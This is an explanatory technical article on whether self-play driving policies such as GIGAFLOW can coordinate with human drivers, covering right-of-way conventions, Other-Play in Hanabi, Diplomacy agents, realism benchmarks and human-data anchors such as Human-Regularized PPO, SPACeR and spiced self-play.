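A short road test would reveal problems with perception, delays and vehicle control, but it could not confirm a low crash rate. A driver would have to cover about 2.5 million km without a police-reported crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes is no higher than the US average of one per 829,000 km. It would meet few drivers who want to cause a crash over that distance, so even a perfect record would not reveal its exploitability.

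## Driving that people can share the road with

Most people on public roads don't want to cause a crash, but they have habits that a self-play driver never encountered in training. A self-play driver that almost never hits copies of itself can still clash with people, because they may follow different rules about who goes first.

### A gap for one car

Suppose a parked van blocks one lane of a narrow street, and two cars approach it from opposite directions. Only one car can pass the van at a time, and each driver either goes or waits. The table gives invented payoffs, with the blocked-lane driver's payoff first.

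| | Driver in the clear lane goes | Driver in the clear lane waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver in the blocked lane goes** | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |
| **Driver in the blocked lane waits** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

The driver in the blocked lane can either wait for the other driver or go first while the other waits. Both rules are Nash equilibria, because neither driver gains by switching alone. A car that is in each lane half the time averages 1.5 points under either rule, so the reward doesn't favor either one.

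Chance decides which rule self-play learns. If the other driver goes with probability $p$, going is worth $2(1-p)-10p=2-12p$ on average, and waiting is worth $p$. Going is better only if $p$ is below $2/13$, or about 15%. Early in training, drivers in both lanes go about half the time, so both learn to wait more often. Eventually, drivers in one lane happen to drop below 15% first. Drivers in the other lane then do better by going, and the more often they go, the better waiting becomes for the first group. A second training run may produce the opposite rule.

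In many countries, people expect the driver in the blocked lane to wait. If the self-play drivers have learned the opposite rule, a meeting with a person goes wrong in either lane:

| Position of the self-play car | Self-play car | Person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked lane | Goes | Goes | Crash, −10 each |
| Clear lane | Waits | Waits | Standstill, 0 each |

The average falls from 1.5 to −5, although each driver follows a rule that works perfectly when everyone follows it. On a real street, drivers can change their minds as they approach, so such a clash would more often end in hard braking or a standoff than in a crash. Sisask and colleagues saw such standoffs in CARLA.

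The philosopher David Lewis called such a rule a convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) summarises his definition as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem which other regularities could also solve. The most familiar convention in traffic is which side of the road to drive on. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), groups of ten simulated drivers learned to reach their goals with a penalty for collisions and no rule about sides. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others right, and a driver from a keep-left group did badly in a keep-right group, and vice versa. Showing a learner 20 observed actions was enough to steer it to the existing convention.

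GIGAFLOW's reward penalises driving against the direction of the lane, which determines which side of the road its drivers use. But the reward has no term for right of way, so the drivers have to work out for themselves who goes first.

Copies can also differ from people in how much room they leave. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, note that self-play drivers may drive much closer to each other than human comfort and reaction times would allow. A car at 36 km/h covers 10 metres in the second or so that a person needs to react, whereas a driver in GIGAFLOW's self-play test could respond after 0.7 metres. Pulling out in front of a copy may be safe at a distance that would force a person to brake hard.

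### Hanabi and partners from other training runs

Researchers call the general problem zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a partner one has never practised with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two players who train together settle on one of the nine and get the full point every time. Strangers who each pick one of the nine match only once in nine attempts on average, so they do better with the tenth, the only one that stands out.

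Hu and colleagues developed a training method, Other-Play, that finds such solutions. It gives each player its own random relabelling of whatever is interchangeable in the game:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\bigl(\pi^1,\ \phi(\pi^2)\bigr)\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, $J$ is their joint score, and $\phi$ is a random relabelling. One player's third lever may be the other's seventh, so they cannot agree on any of the nine. The only lever both can recognise is the one with the different payoff.

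The main experiment used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to exchange hints. The highest possible score is 25. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player. Hu and colleagues trained 12 networks with each method.

| Training method | Score with a copy | Score with networks from other runs |
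|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with an extra task (recognising playable cards) | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play networks had developed private codes. In one pair, a player hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". MacQueen and Wright found the same kind of failure in a miniature version of Hanabi, where 30 self-play runs produced different codes.

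Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. Each bot played each of the 20 shuffled decks with one person, and the Other-Play bot did better on 15 decks and tied on two.

The self-play bot in this experiment had scored 20.99 when paired with networks from other training runs that differed only in their random starting point. A self-play driver could likewise do well among drivers trained separately by the same method and still do badly among people. People also care about more than the score. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a later paper on Hanabi, cites a 2021 experiment in which people preferred rule-based partners to learned ones even though the scores were similar.

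Hu and colleagues mention cars from different manufacturers as an application of zero-shot coordination. Other-Play would suit cars that only have to coordinate with each other, because it steers them away from arbitrary conventions. But a car driving among people has to follow the arbitrary conventions that already exist, and Other-Play's relabelling can't reveal which side of the road people use. GIGAFLOW's mirrored maps don't have the same effect as Other-Play, because they flip the whole map for every driver at once, so the drivers can still share a convention.

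### Self-play in Diplomacy

Hanabi is purely cooperative, while drivers have partly conflicting interests. Diplomacy is closer to traffic in this respect, because its players compete for territory but need allies. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained the agent DORA by self-play, without human games, to play a version of Diplomacy in which players can't talk.

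DORA beat top human players in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, averaging a score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after correcting for luck. The two-player game is zero-sum, so there is no partner to coordinate with.

In the full game with seven players, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one program among six copies of another. A program as strong as the other six would average 14.3%. SearchBot, one of the strongest earlier programs, had learned from human games.

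| Single player | Six others | Score of the single player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

The newcomer does badly in every row, even when the others come from the same training method. Strength alone doesn't explain this, because a stronger program would do well in both positions. Bakhtin and colleagues' explanation is that a unit can support an ally's attack only if its order matches the attack exactly, so a player who expects a different attack contributes nothing.

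A single self-play car on a public road is in the same position as the single DORA among the SearchBots, which scored about a quarter less than an equal share. That is a much milder failure than SearchBot's among the DORAs, but the stakes are higher on the road, where misjudging a gap can kill people rather than just lose points. The seven-player games also had no human players, so they only show a clash with programs that learned from people.

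The starting point of training made a large difference. When Bakhtin and colleagues started nearly the same algorithm from a network trained on human games, the resulting agent scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but 3.2% among six DORAs. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* builds on this by keeping self-play close to human play throughout training.

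### Do random driving styles prevent conventions?

GIGAFLOW's drivers may be less likely to develop private conventions than DORA or the Hanabi bots, because the copies they train with are hard to predict. Relying on a Hanabi partner's code works if the partner always uses it. In GIGAFLOW, hidden goals, random reward weights and scripted faults make such reliance risky. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that the policy must therefore learn to be robust to unpredictable drivers. A driver that adapts to what the other car does has less need for a convention.

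In the game with the parked van, the convention can survive a fair amount of randomness. Suppose the drivers in training follow the rule that the blocked lane goes first, but some share of them go regardless of their lane. An ordinary driver in the blocked lane still does better by going as long as that share is below 15%. But if the penalty for a crash is 50 points instead of 10, the limit drops to $2/53$, or about 4%.

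Above the limit, ordinary drivers in both lanes do better by waiting, so when two of them meet, they wait for each other. In a simulator where cars can creep forward and watch each other, they would usually resolve this standoff through caution, but the random traffic gives them no reason to adopt the rule that people use.

Random reward weights may also leave a shared convention in place. A weight changes how much risk a driver takes, but every driver runs the same network, so they could all give priority to the car closer to the gap and differ only in how strictly they follow that rule. The Tartu drivers also had random reward weights, and they settled who went first regardless of give-way lines.

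GIGAFLOW's high scores among IDM cars are evidence in its favour, but a mismatch over who goes first could easily go unnoticed in such traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues do not report a more direct test, which would be to train GIGAFLOW twice from different random starting points and let the two policies meet at bottlenecks and unmarked junctions.

### Human-like and human-compatible driving

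Imitating people is one way to make a car compatible with human drivers, but a car can also be compatible without driving as they do. For example, a car that keeps slightly below the speed limit, leaves a large gap and slows early when it intends to give way would score poorly on any measure of similarity to recorded driving, because few people drive like this. Other drivers would still find it easy to predict. Giving way too often would make it less compatible, because a car that lets everybody through at a busy junction blocks the people behind it.

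A network that copies people closely also copies their tailgating and late braking, and any errors in the data. When Cornelisse and Vinitsky made simulated cars repeat actions reconstructed from human recordings, the cars left the road in more than 12% of cases. Errors in the reconstruction probably caused much of this, but a network that imitated the data perfectly would learn those errors too.

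In published results, the policy that drives most like recorded humans is often not the safest. On Waymax, GIGAFLOW was on average 5.87 metres from where the recorded human had been at the same moment, compared with 2.26 metres for the behaviour-cloning policy, but GIGAFLOW had less than a tenth as many collisions. Cornelisse and colleagues found that SMART, the network that imitates recorded traffic, had the highest realism score in their comparison (0.755) but more at-fault collisions than less realistic self-play drivers trained with a little human data.

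Compatibility also depends on whether people can tell what a car is about to do. GIGAFLOW's twelve actions only change a car's speed and direction, so its drivers cannot use turn signals, and they cannot observe anyone else's. Copies of the policy seem to coordinate well enough through movement alone, but a person waiting to cross or pull out would expect a signal.

### GIGAFLOW's realism score

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues support their claim of realistic driving with WOSAC, a benchmark that measures how probable recorded behaviour is under a policy's simulated traffic. In their tests, GIGAFLOW scored 0.619 and a policy that keeps every road user still scored 0.501. The recorded trajectories themselves score 0.722, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1.

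| Component | Everyone stands still | GIGAFLOW | Recorded road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.041 | 0.261 | 0.561 |
| Acceleration | 0.061 | 0.253 | 0.330 |
| Turning speed | 0.498 | 0.506 | 0.563 |
| Turning acceleration | 0.320 | 0.476 | 0.489 |
| Distance to the nearest object | 0.055 | 0.316 | 0.485 |
| Collisions | 0.947 | 0.947 | 1.000 |
| Time to collision | 0.736 | 0.808 | 0.881 |
| Distance to the road edge | 0.241 | 0.545 | 0.713 |
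| Leaving the road | 0.858 | 0.910 | 1.000 |
| **Overall** | **0.501** | **0.619** | **0.722** |

GIGAFLOW's score is just over halfway between the scores for standing still and for the recorded trajectories. The comparison included ten competition entries, all trained on human data, and GIGAFLOW beat five of them and lost to the rest. This is a good result for a policy that had never received human data, but some components of the score are much more informative than others.

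GIGAFLOW's highest score is for collisions, but standing still scores almost the same, so the score is no evidence of driving skill. Standing still scores well because most stationary road users don't collide, like most of the recorded ones. Many of the recorded "collisions" also aren't crashes. Pedestrians account for most of them, presumably because people who walk side by side overlap in the data. Stationary road users "collide" in 60% of the cases in which the recorded ones do, which suggests many of the overlaps exist from the start.

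Speed is GIGAFLOW's weakest component relative to the recorded trajectories, and all ten competition entries scored higher on it. This may be partly because WOSAC doesn't provide the recorded drivers' destinations. GIGAFLOW had to guess a destination for every vehicle, favoring destinations its critic rated highly. It may therefore have given a driver who was looking for a parking space a destination down the road.

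The reward probably contributes too, because discounting makes earlier arrival worth more. Cornelisse and colleagues measured the effect in their own self-play drivers, which did have the recorded destinations. Without human data in training, these drivers followed roughly the same path as people but much faster, with errors of 13.3 metres along the direction of travel and only 2.4 metres sideways.

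The overall score also includes the pedestrians' motion, which came from a simple rule rather than from GIGAFLOW. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also added small random errors to all positions to imitate sensor noise. This raised the score by about 0.02, a sixth of GIGAFLOW's lead over standing still, and the gain is unrelated to how the policy drives. The scores use the 2023 version of the metric, so they may not be comparable with those in later papers.

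Even a perfect WOSAC score would not establish that a policy is compatible with human drivers. The same policy drives all the vehicles, so the benchmark cannot measure how a person would respond to one of them.

### Replayed people and IDM cars

Human replay comes closer, because the tested policy has to fit into gaps that real people left. But those people were reacting to the driver the policy replaced. If someone slowed down to let that driver merge, the replayed car slows down at the same moment, even if the tested policy has its car waiting somewhere else.

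In experiments by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, the collision rate of ordinary self-play drivers rose from 8.9% among copies of themselves to 27.3% among replayed human drivers. Some of these collisions may come from clashing conventions and others from replayed cars that could not brake, but the overall rate doesn't show how many came from each.

A driver can also learn to do well on this test without becoming good at driving in traffic. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some drivers among replayed human drivers, who don't respond to other cars, instead of among copies of themselves. The trained drivers had at-fault collisions in only 0.2–0.3% of scenes in replay, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes among copies of themselves.

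IDM cars respond to other drivers, but they always brake for one that forces its way in, while a person might brake too late or refuse to make room. A driver that waits for an IDM car to let it in may wait indefinitely.

Networks trained to imitate people, such as SMART, can both react and drive in a human-like way. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* notes that researchers increasingly use such imitators in place of human partners because tests with people are expensive. But the imitators learned from people dealing with other people, so their response to a car that behaves in an unfamiliar way, which is the response that matters for compatibility, is an extrapolation.

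### Who is at fault

Cornelisse and colleagues use the rule from NAVSIM, another driving benchmark, to decide which collisions in replay are the tested driver's fault. The rule depends mainly on the position of the cars at the moment of contact. The tested car is at fault if its front hits another road user, if it hits a stationary one, or if the contact is from the side while the tested car is straddling lanes or off the road. It is not at fault if it is standing still or another car hits it from behind.

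This works for the common case of a replayed car that runs into a slower one, but other cases are doubtful:

- **Cutting in.** The tested car pulls in just ahead of another car, which hits it from behind. The rule clears the tested car, although most people would blame it.
- **A replayed car cuts in.** The tested car hits it with its front and is at fault, even if no driver could have stopped in time. Cornelisse and colleagues found such cases among their most difficult scenes.
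- **Stopping without reason.** A car that stops in the middle of a junction is not at fault for being hit.
- **The parked van.** In a head-on crash at the gap, the tested car is at fault whether or not it had the right of way.

Which driver ranks better can depend on which collisions are counted. In replayed traffic, SMART collided in 4.4% of scenes and a self-play driver trained without human data collided in 2.7%. When only at-fault collisions were counted, SMART did better, at 1.6% against 2.1%. SMART may drive more slowly and get hit from behind more often, in which case it is right to exclude those collisions. The at-fault measure could also exclude some collisions that result from bad driving. Cornelisse and colleagues say that how to define a fair collision-avoidance benchmark is a difficult open question.

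Neither count includes people who have to brake hard, swerve or wait because of the tested car. Most clashes between driving conventions would probably take one of these forms.

### Tests with people

There seems to be no published study in which people in a driving simulator shared the road with self-play drivers. In two related simulator studies, a learned policy coached or advised people but did not control the other traffic. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), 41 people sat in a moving simulator with a wrap-around screen and observed a learned racing driver that served as their coach. In *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024), 16 people drove in a simulator while a learned policy advised them on how to reduce congestion.

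The Hanabi experiment would be a useful model. People could approach the same bottleneck or junction several times without knowing whether a self-play policy, an imitation network or another person was driving the oncoming car. Crashes would probably be too rare to compare, but researchers could measure hard braking, how long it took both cars to get through, and how often each driver went first. They could also ask people how safe they felt.

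Repeated encounters would show whether people get used to a self-play driver's habits. GIGAFLOW's policy has no memory and doesn't learn after training, so only the person could adapt.

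## Adding human driving data to self-play

Developers can teach a self-play driver some human habits by training a network to imitate recorded human drivers, then penalising the self-play driver for choosing its actions differently from that network. Cornelisse and Vinitsky brought this method from games such as Diplomacy to driving in 2024, calling it Human-Regularized PPO. In *SPACER* (2025), Chang, Rangesh and colleagues used an imitation model trained on far more data. Cornelisse and colleagues then measured how little human data is enough, using a method they call spiced self-play.

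In tests among replayed human drivers, adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to self-play cut the trained drivers' at-fault collisions by two thirds. But the trained drivers also left the road more often, and the share of trips they completed safely hardly changed.

### The anchor policy and the penalty

The method has three steps:

1. A network learns to predict what recorded drivers did in each situation. This is the anchor policy, $\tau$.
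2. The developers freeze the anchor, so its weights no longer change.
3. A new policy, $\pi_\theta$, learns by self-play. In every situation it reaches, both networks give a probability for each possible action, and the training adds a penalty that grows with the difference between them.

In spiced self-play, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\bigr)\right]$$

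Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss, $o$ is an observation from the learner's own driving, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\,\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

A network that only imitates people tends to drift, because a small error takes it into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it makes a larger one. Self-play lets the learner practise recovering from these errors, but the anchor still has to supply action probabilities in situations it never trained on, and it may give a high probability to a wrong action. Cornelisse and Vinitsky measured their anchor's uncertainty on a scale from 0 (certain) to 6.48 (all 651 actions equally likely). It averaged 0.10 for familiar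 cars and only about 0.26 for unfamiliar ones.

### How the penalty competes with the reward

Suppose a car is waiting to pull out and can either go or wait. In this situation, people go 20% of the time. If going is worth $\Delta$ more than waiting in expected return, the learner settles at the probability of going, $\pi$, at which the two pulls cancel out:

$$\Delta\,\pi(1-\pi)=\lambda\,(\pi-0.2)$$

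The left side is the pull of the reward and the right side is the pull of the anchor. With $\lambda=0.075$, the value in spiced self-play, the results are:

| Advantage of going, $\Delta$ | How often the learner goes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 1 | 94% |

This calculation ignores the clipping and the small bonus for variety used in real training. The anchor mostly determines which action the policy takes when the options earn similar rewards, but large differences in reward outweigh it.

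Human driving data is useful for learning conventions. When two cars meet beside a parked van, either rule about who goes first earns the same average reward, so even a weak anchor to human data could tip self-play towards the rule people use, but only if the recordings contain enough such encounters.

### What the order of the two policies changes

The KL divergence weights each action by how often the first policy chooses it, so its value depends on whether the anchor, which represents human driving, or the learner comes first. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) calls the divergence "forward" when the fixed policy (here, the anchor) comes first and "reverse" when the learner does. It also gives the gradient of each version, which can be used to calculate how strongly each penalty affects the probability of going.

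| | Learner has almost stopped doing what people do | Learner does what people almost never do |
|---|---|---|
| People go | 20% | 1% |
| Learner goes | 1% | 20% |
| Penalty, anchor first | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Penalty, learner first | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Pull, anchor first | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Pull, learner first | 0.03 | 0.51 |

For example, the anchor-first penalty in the left column is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.99)+0.2\ln(0.2/0.01)\approx 0.43$. The pull is equally strong in both cases when the anchor comes first. When the learner comes first, the penalty strongly suppresses actions that people avoid but does little to restore human actions the learner has dropped.

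The difference grows at the extremes, and if the learner stops going altogether, the anchor-first penalty becomes infinite while the learner-first penalty never exceeds 0.22. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes the same contrast: an anchor-first penalty favors covering all the common choices, while a learner-first penalty allows concentrating on one of them. For example, if people pass an obstacle on either side equally often, a driver trained with a learner-first penalty can always pass on the left and incur only a limited penalty.

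An overconfident anchor causes the opposite problem. If it gives almost no probability to an action that the learner takes, the learner-first penalty can become very large. This made training unstable for Chang and colleagues, who used a small imitation network as the anchor and had to keep its probabilities from falling below $10^{-20}$.

Wang and colleagues put the anchor first in NOMAD, their method for adapting a driving policy to a new city, so that the policy would keep actions that people are likely to take. Human-Regularized PPO and spiced self-play use the same order, while SPACeR puts the learned policy first.

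The order may matter little once the two policies are close. If people go 20% of the time and the learner goes 22% of the time, both penalties are about 0.0012. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on training language models, reports that the two orders often lead to similar results for this reason. A self-play driver that starts from random behaviour is far from its anchor, so the order probably matters most early in training. Chang and colleagues tried both orders in their own version of Human-Regularized PPO. They reported results for the better one, which puts the anchor first, and found that the choice did not affect their main conclusions.

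### Three ways to use an anchor

| | Human-Regularized PPO | SPACeR | Spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Nocturne | GPUDrive | PufferDrive |
| Human data for the anchor | 30 minutes | About 500,000 Waymo scenes | 10 minutes to 30 hours |
| First in the KL divergence | Anchor | Learner | Anchor |
| Scenes for self-play | 200 | 10,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Transitions | 140 million | 1 billion | 20 billion |
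| Training time | 5 days on one GPU | 1–2 days on one A100 GPU | 15 hours on one consumer GPU |

### Human-Regularized PPO

Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained their drivers in Nocturne, a two-dimensional simulator that loads Waymo scenes and runs at about 2,000 steps a second. Each driver could see only what was within 80 metres in front of it, and other objects could block its view. It earned 1 point for reaching its goal. Crashing or leaving the road carried no penalty, but it removed the car from the scene, so the driver could no longer earn the point.

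The anchor learned from 200 nine-second recordings, imitating only the car that made each recording, because the recorded positions of other cars were less accurate. The loss weighted PPO at 0.94 and the KL penalty at 0.06.

The table shows the results on 10,000 scenes that the drivers had not trained on.

| Driver | Collisions among copies | Collisions among replayed people | Left the road among replayed people | Goals reached among replayed people |
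|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 7.0% | 67.4% |
| Human-Regularized PPO | 6.4% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 76.3% |
| Anchor alone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 19.1% | 44.0% |

Adding human data to self-play nearly halved collisions with cars replaying recorded human driving. The resulting policy collided about as often as the imitation policy used as its anchor, but reached its goal much more often. The paper's abstract reports much better figures, a 93% success rate and a 3% collision rate, but these come from the 200 training scenes, with copies of the policy driving every car.

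Adding human data helped most where paths crossed. In the training scenes, plain self-play drivers whose path crossed at least one other vehicle's collided with replayed human drivers in 40–65% of cases. The regularised drivers' collision rate was only 5–8 percentage points higher with replayed human drivers than with copies of themselves.

It is less clear that the drivers had learned human conventions. In the same 200 scenes, 73% of all recorded cars never crossed another car's path. If the recording cars were typical, the anchor's 30 minutes of data contained only about 54 cars that did, a small number for learning who goes first at different kinds of junctions. After inspecting 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the lower collision rate to a driving style that fits the recordings better and to larger distances from other cars, which help even a driver that does not know the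 local rule.

The anchor can also make driving worse. Cornelisse and Vinitsky trained ten networks with each method on 50 scenes, and on average the regularised networks more often collided (5.0% against 3.3%) and left the road (5.1% against 3.5%). Copies of the same network apparently drove all the cars in this comparison. Human habits offer no advantage among copies, so the penalty mainly limits what the driver can learn.

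### SPACeR

SPACeR is mainly meant to provide realistic traffic for testing other driving systems. Its anchor is a tokenised traffic model, which predicts each road user's next movement much as a language model predicts the next word. It selects from a fixed list of 200 movements, or tokens, each lasting 0.2 seconds. Chang and colleagues used a version of the SMART model given extra training with a method called CAT-K. This model has 3.2 million weights, about 50 times as many as the SPACeR driver.

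The learner chooses from the same 200 tokens as the anchor, so training can compare their probabilities directly. The anchor receives the whole scene and its recent history, while each learner receives only a snapshot of its surroundings within 50 metres. After training, the learner drives without the anchor.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t=w_{\text{goal}}\,G_t-0.75\,C_t-0.75\,O_t+\alpha\,\ln\tau(a_t\mid s_t)$$

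where $G_t$, $C_t$ and $O_t$ are 1 if the driver reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road, and 0 otherwise. The last term rewards the driver for choosing actions that the anchor considers likely in the full scene $s_t$. A separate KL penalty with weight $\beta$ compares all the probabilities.

These two terms overlap, because the KL divergence with the learner first can be written as

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)=-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\ln\tau(a)\right]-H(\pi)$$

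where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the learner's choices are. The KL penalty therefore already rewards likely actions and adds a bonus for variety. If people wait 80% of the time, the likelihood reward alone would teach a driver to wait every time, while the KL penalty alone would teach it to wait 80% of the time.

The experimental results are consistent with this. Drivers with only the task reward scored 0.70 on WOSAC's realism metric, and adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69. Adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. Replacing the goal reward with only penalties for collisions and leaving the road raised the score to 0.74, and adding the likelihood reward then made no difference.

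| Driver | Realism | Realism of speed and acceleration | Distance from the recording | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 0.710 | 0.327 | 12.7 m | 212 |
| Human-Regularized PPO | 0.716 | 0.341 | 12.3 m | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 0.411 | 4.1 m | 212 |
| SMART | 0.720 | 0.450 | 1.8 m | 22.5 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.766 | 0.490 | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

SPACeR runs at 211.8 scenes a second, just over nine times as fast as the imitation models' 22.5. Plain self-play is equally fast, because the speed comes from the small network rather than the anchor. SPACeR closes a little over half of the realism gap between plain self-play and the best imitation model. Chang and colleagues report that it also collides and leaves the road less often than either imitation model.

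The comparison with Human-Regularized PPO is less informative because SPACeR's lead may come as much from a stronger penalty as from a better anchor. Chang and colleagues had to keep Human-Regularized PPO's KL weight at 0.01 because larger values made training unstable, while SPACeR's tokenised anchor allowed weights of up to 1. The anchor's realism mattered surprisingly little. With an anchor of only 0.3 million parameters that scored 0.64 for realism, the SPACeR driver still scored 0.73.

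None of these scores measures how well SPACeR drives among people. To test whether its traffic reacts to others, Chang and colleagues scored about 40 planners in SPACeR traffic, in CAT-K traffic and in replayed traffic, which can't react. The planners' scores in SPACeR traffic correlated less with their scores in replayed traffic than their scores in CAT-K traffic did. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SPACeR's drivers react more, but drivers that reacted unrealistically would also lower the correlation.

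### Spiced self-play

Cornelisse and colleagues returned to a small anchor and scaled up the self-play instead. Their drivers trained for 20 billion transitions, or about 63 years of driving, earning 1 point for reaching the goal and losing 1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained four anchors on 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 recordings, or roughly 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours. As before, the recordings cover only the car with the sensors. An expert drove it, so the anchors learned the habits of professionals rather than average motorists.

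The table shows how the drivers did in 10,000 unseen scenes, where the movements of the people around them were replayed from recordings. A trip counts as safe if the driver reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Driver | Human data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Safe trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
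| Spiced self-play | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Spiced self-play | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| SMART with CAT-K | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, spiced self-play had fewer than half as many at-fault collisions as an imitation model trained on all 52 days of data. It also did far better than its anchor, which completed 37% of trips safely. Using more than 30 minutes of data helped little. The realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with the first 30 minutes and then stayed about the same.

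SMART's success rates are less useful for comparison. Traffic models like it normally receive no destination, so they can drive well without reaching the recorded goal.

### What the human data cost

With 30 minutes of human driving data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds but departures from the road more than doubled, so the share of safe trips rose only from 96.7% to 96.8%. The gains with 3 and 30 hours of data were also small, at 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, with margins of error of about half a point.

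Some of these departures may come from errors in the data. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the human recordings using the simulator's set of actions, the cars left the road in 1.2% of cases, nearly the same rate as the spiced drivers. The spiced drivers may have copied such errors from the recordings, or copied real mistakes from the anchor. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that cars left the road more often when the penalty was stronger, and attributed this to the driver copying some of the anchor's bad actions.

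Drivers trained with only 10 minutes of human data collided more often overall than those trained without any. The increase came from collisions that the scoring rule does not blame on the tested driver, which rose from 0.6% of scenes in plain self-play to 2.5%. The rate was 1.3% with 30 minutes of data and returned to 0.6% only with 30 hours. One likely reason is that spiced drivers travel more slowly and replayed cars cannot brake for them. Spiced drivers took 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, against 3.8 seconds for plain self-play. A driver that is often hit from behind may also be braking where people do not expect it.

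The spiced drivers' at-fault collisions also seem to have been less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much each crash changed the tested car's speed. The largest change fell from 14.8 to 7.4 m/s, and the share of crashes with a change above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

These percentages fit totals of 86 crashes without human data and 51 with it, or about 20 severe crashes compared with one. They cannot be shares of all the crashes the paper lists, which number 213 without human data and 62 with it. One crash out of 62 would be 1.6% and two would be 3.2%, and the published figure matches neither. The difference is still large, but it rests on fewer crashes than the paper suggests, and the paper does not explain which ones it left out.

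### Harder scenes and cars that react

Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the drivers on the 200 scenes in which the recorded car crossed the most paths, once among replayed human traffic and once among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM).

| Human data | At fault, replayed people | Safe trips, replayed people | At fault, IDM cars | Safe trips, IDM cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
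| None | 4.9% | 90.8% | 3.8% | 89.3% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 93.1% | 2.8% | 89.0% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 93.5% | 3.6% | 89.0% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 94.9% | 2.2% | 90.8% |

Adding human data clearly helped when the policy drove among replayed human drivers, and even increased total safe trips. Among IDM cars, adding up to 3 hours of data made no difference to safe trips. One would expect this contrast if the data mainly helps the policy match the timing of recorded traffic.

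Cornelisse and colleagues write that the spiced drivers still lead SMART by the same margin on these scenes. However, the spiced drivers no longer lead in at-fault collisions, where SMART's rate of 2.7% was in the middle of their range.

### Reward terms or recorded driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used reward terms and randomisation, not human data, to get natural driving from GIGAFLOW. Cornelisse and colleagues call this approach "brittle and labor-intensive". They count nine separately tuned reward terms in GIGAFLOW and argue that a short period of collecting human driving data can replace that tuning.

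The criticism that reward shaping takes a lot of work is plausible. Someone has to notice each unwanted habit, find a term that discourages it and balance that term against the others. This can go wrong, as when the Tartu drivers swung into the oncoming lane to avoid a red-light penalty. But an anchor also needs tuning. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine weights for its penalty, and the 10-minute results show that a poor anchor can do harm.

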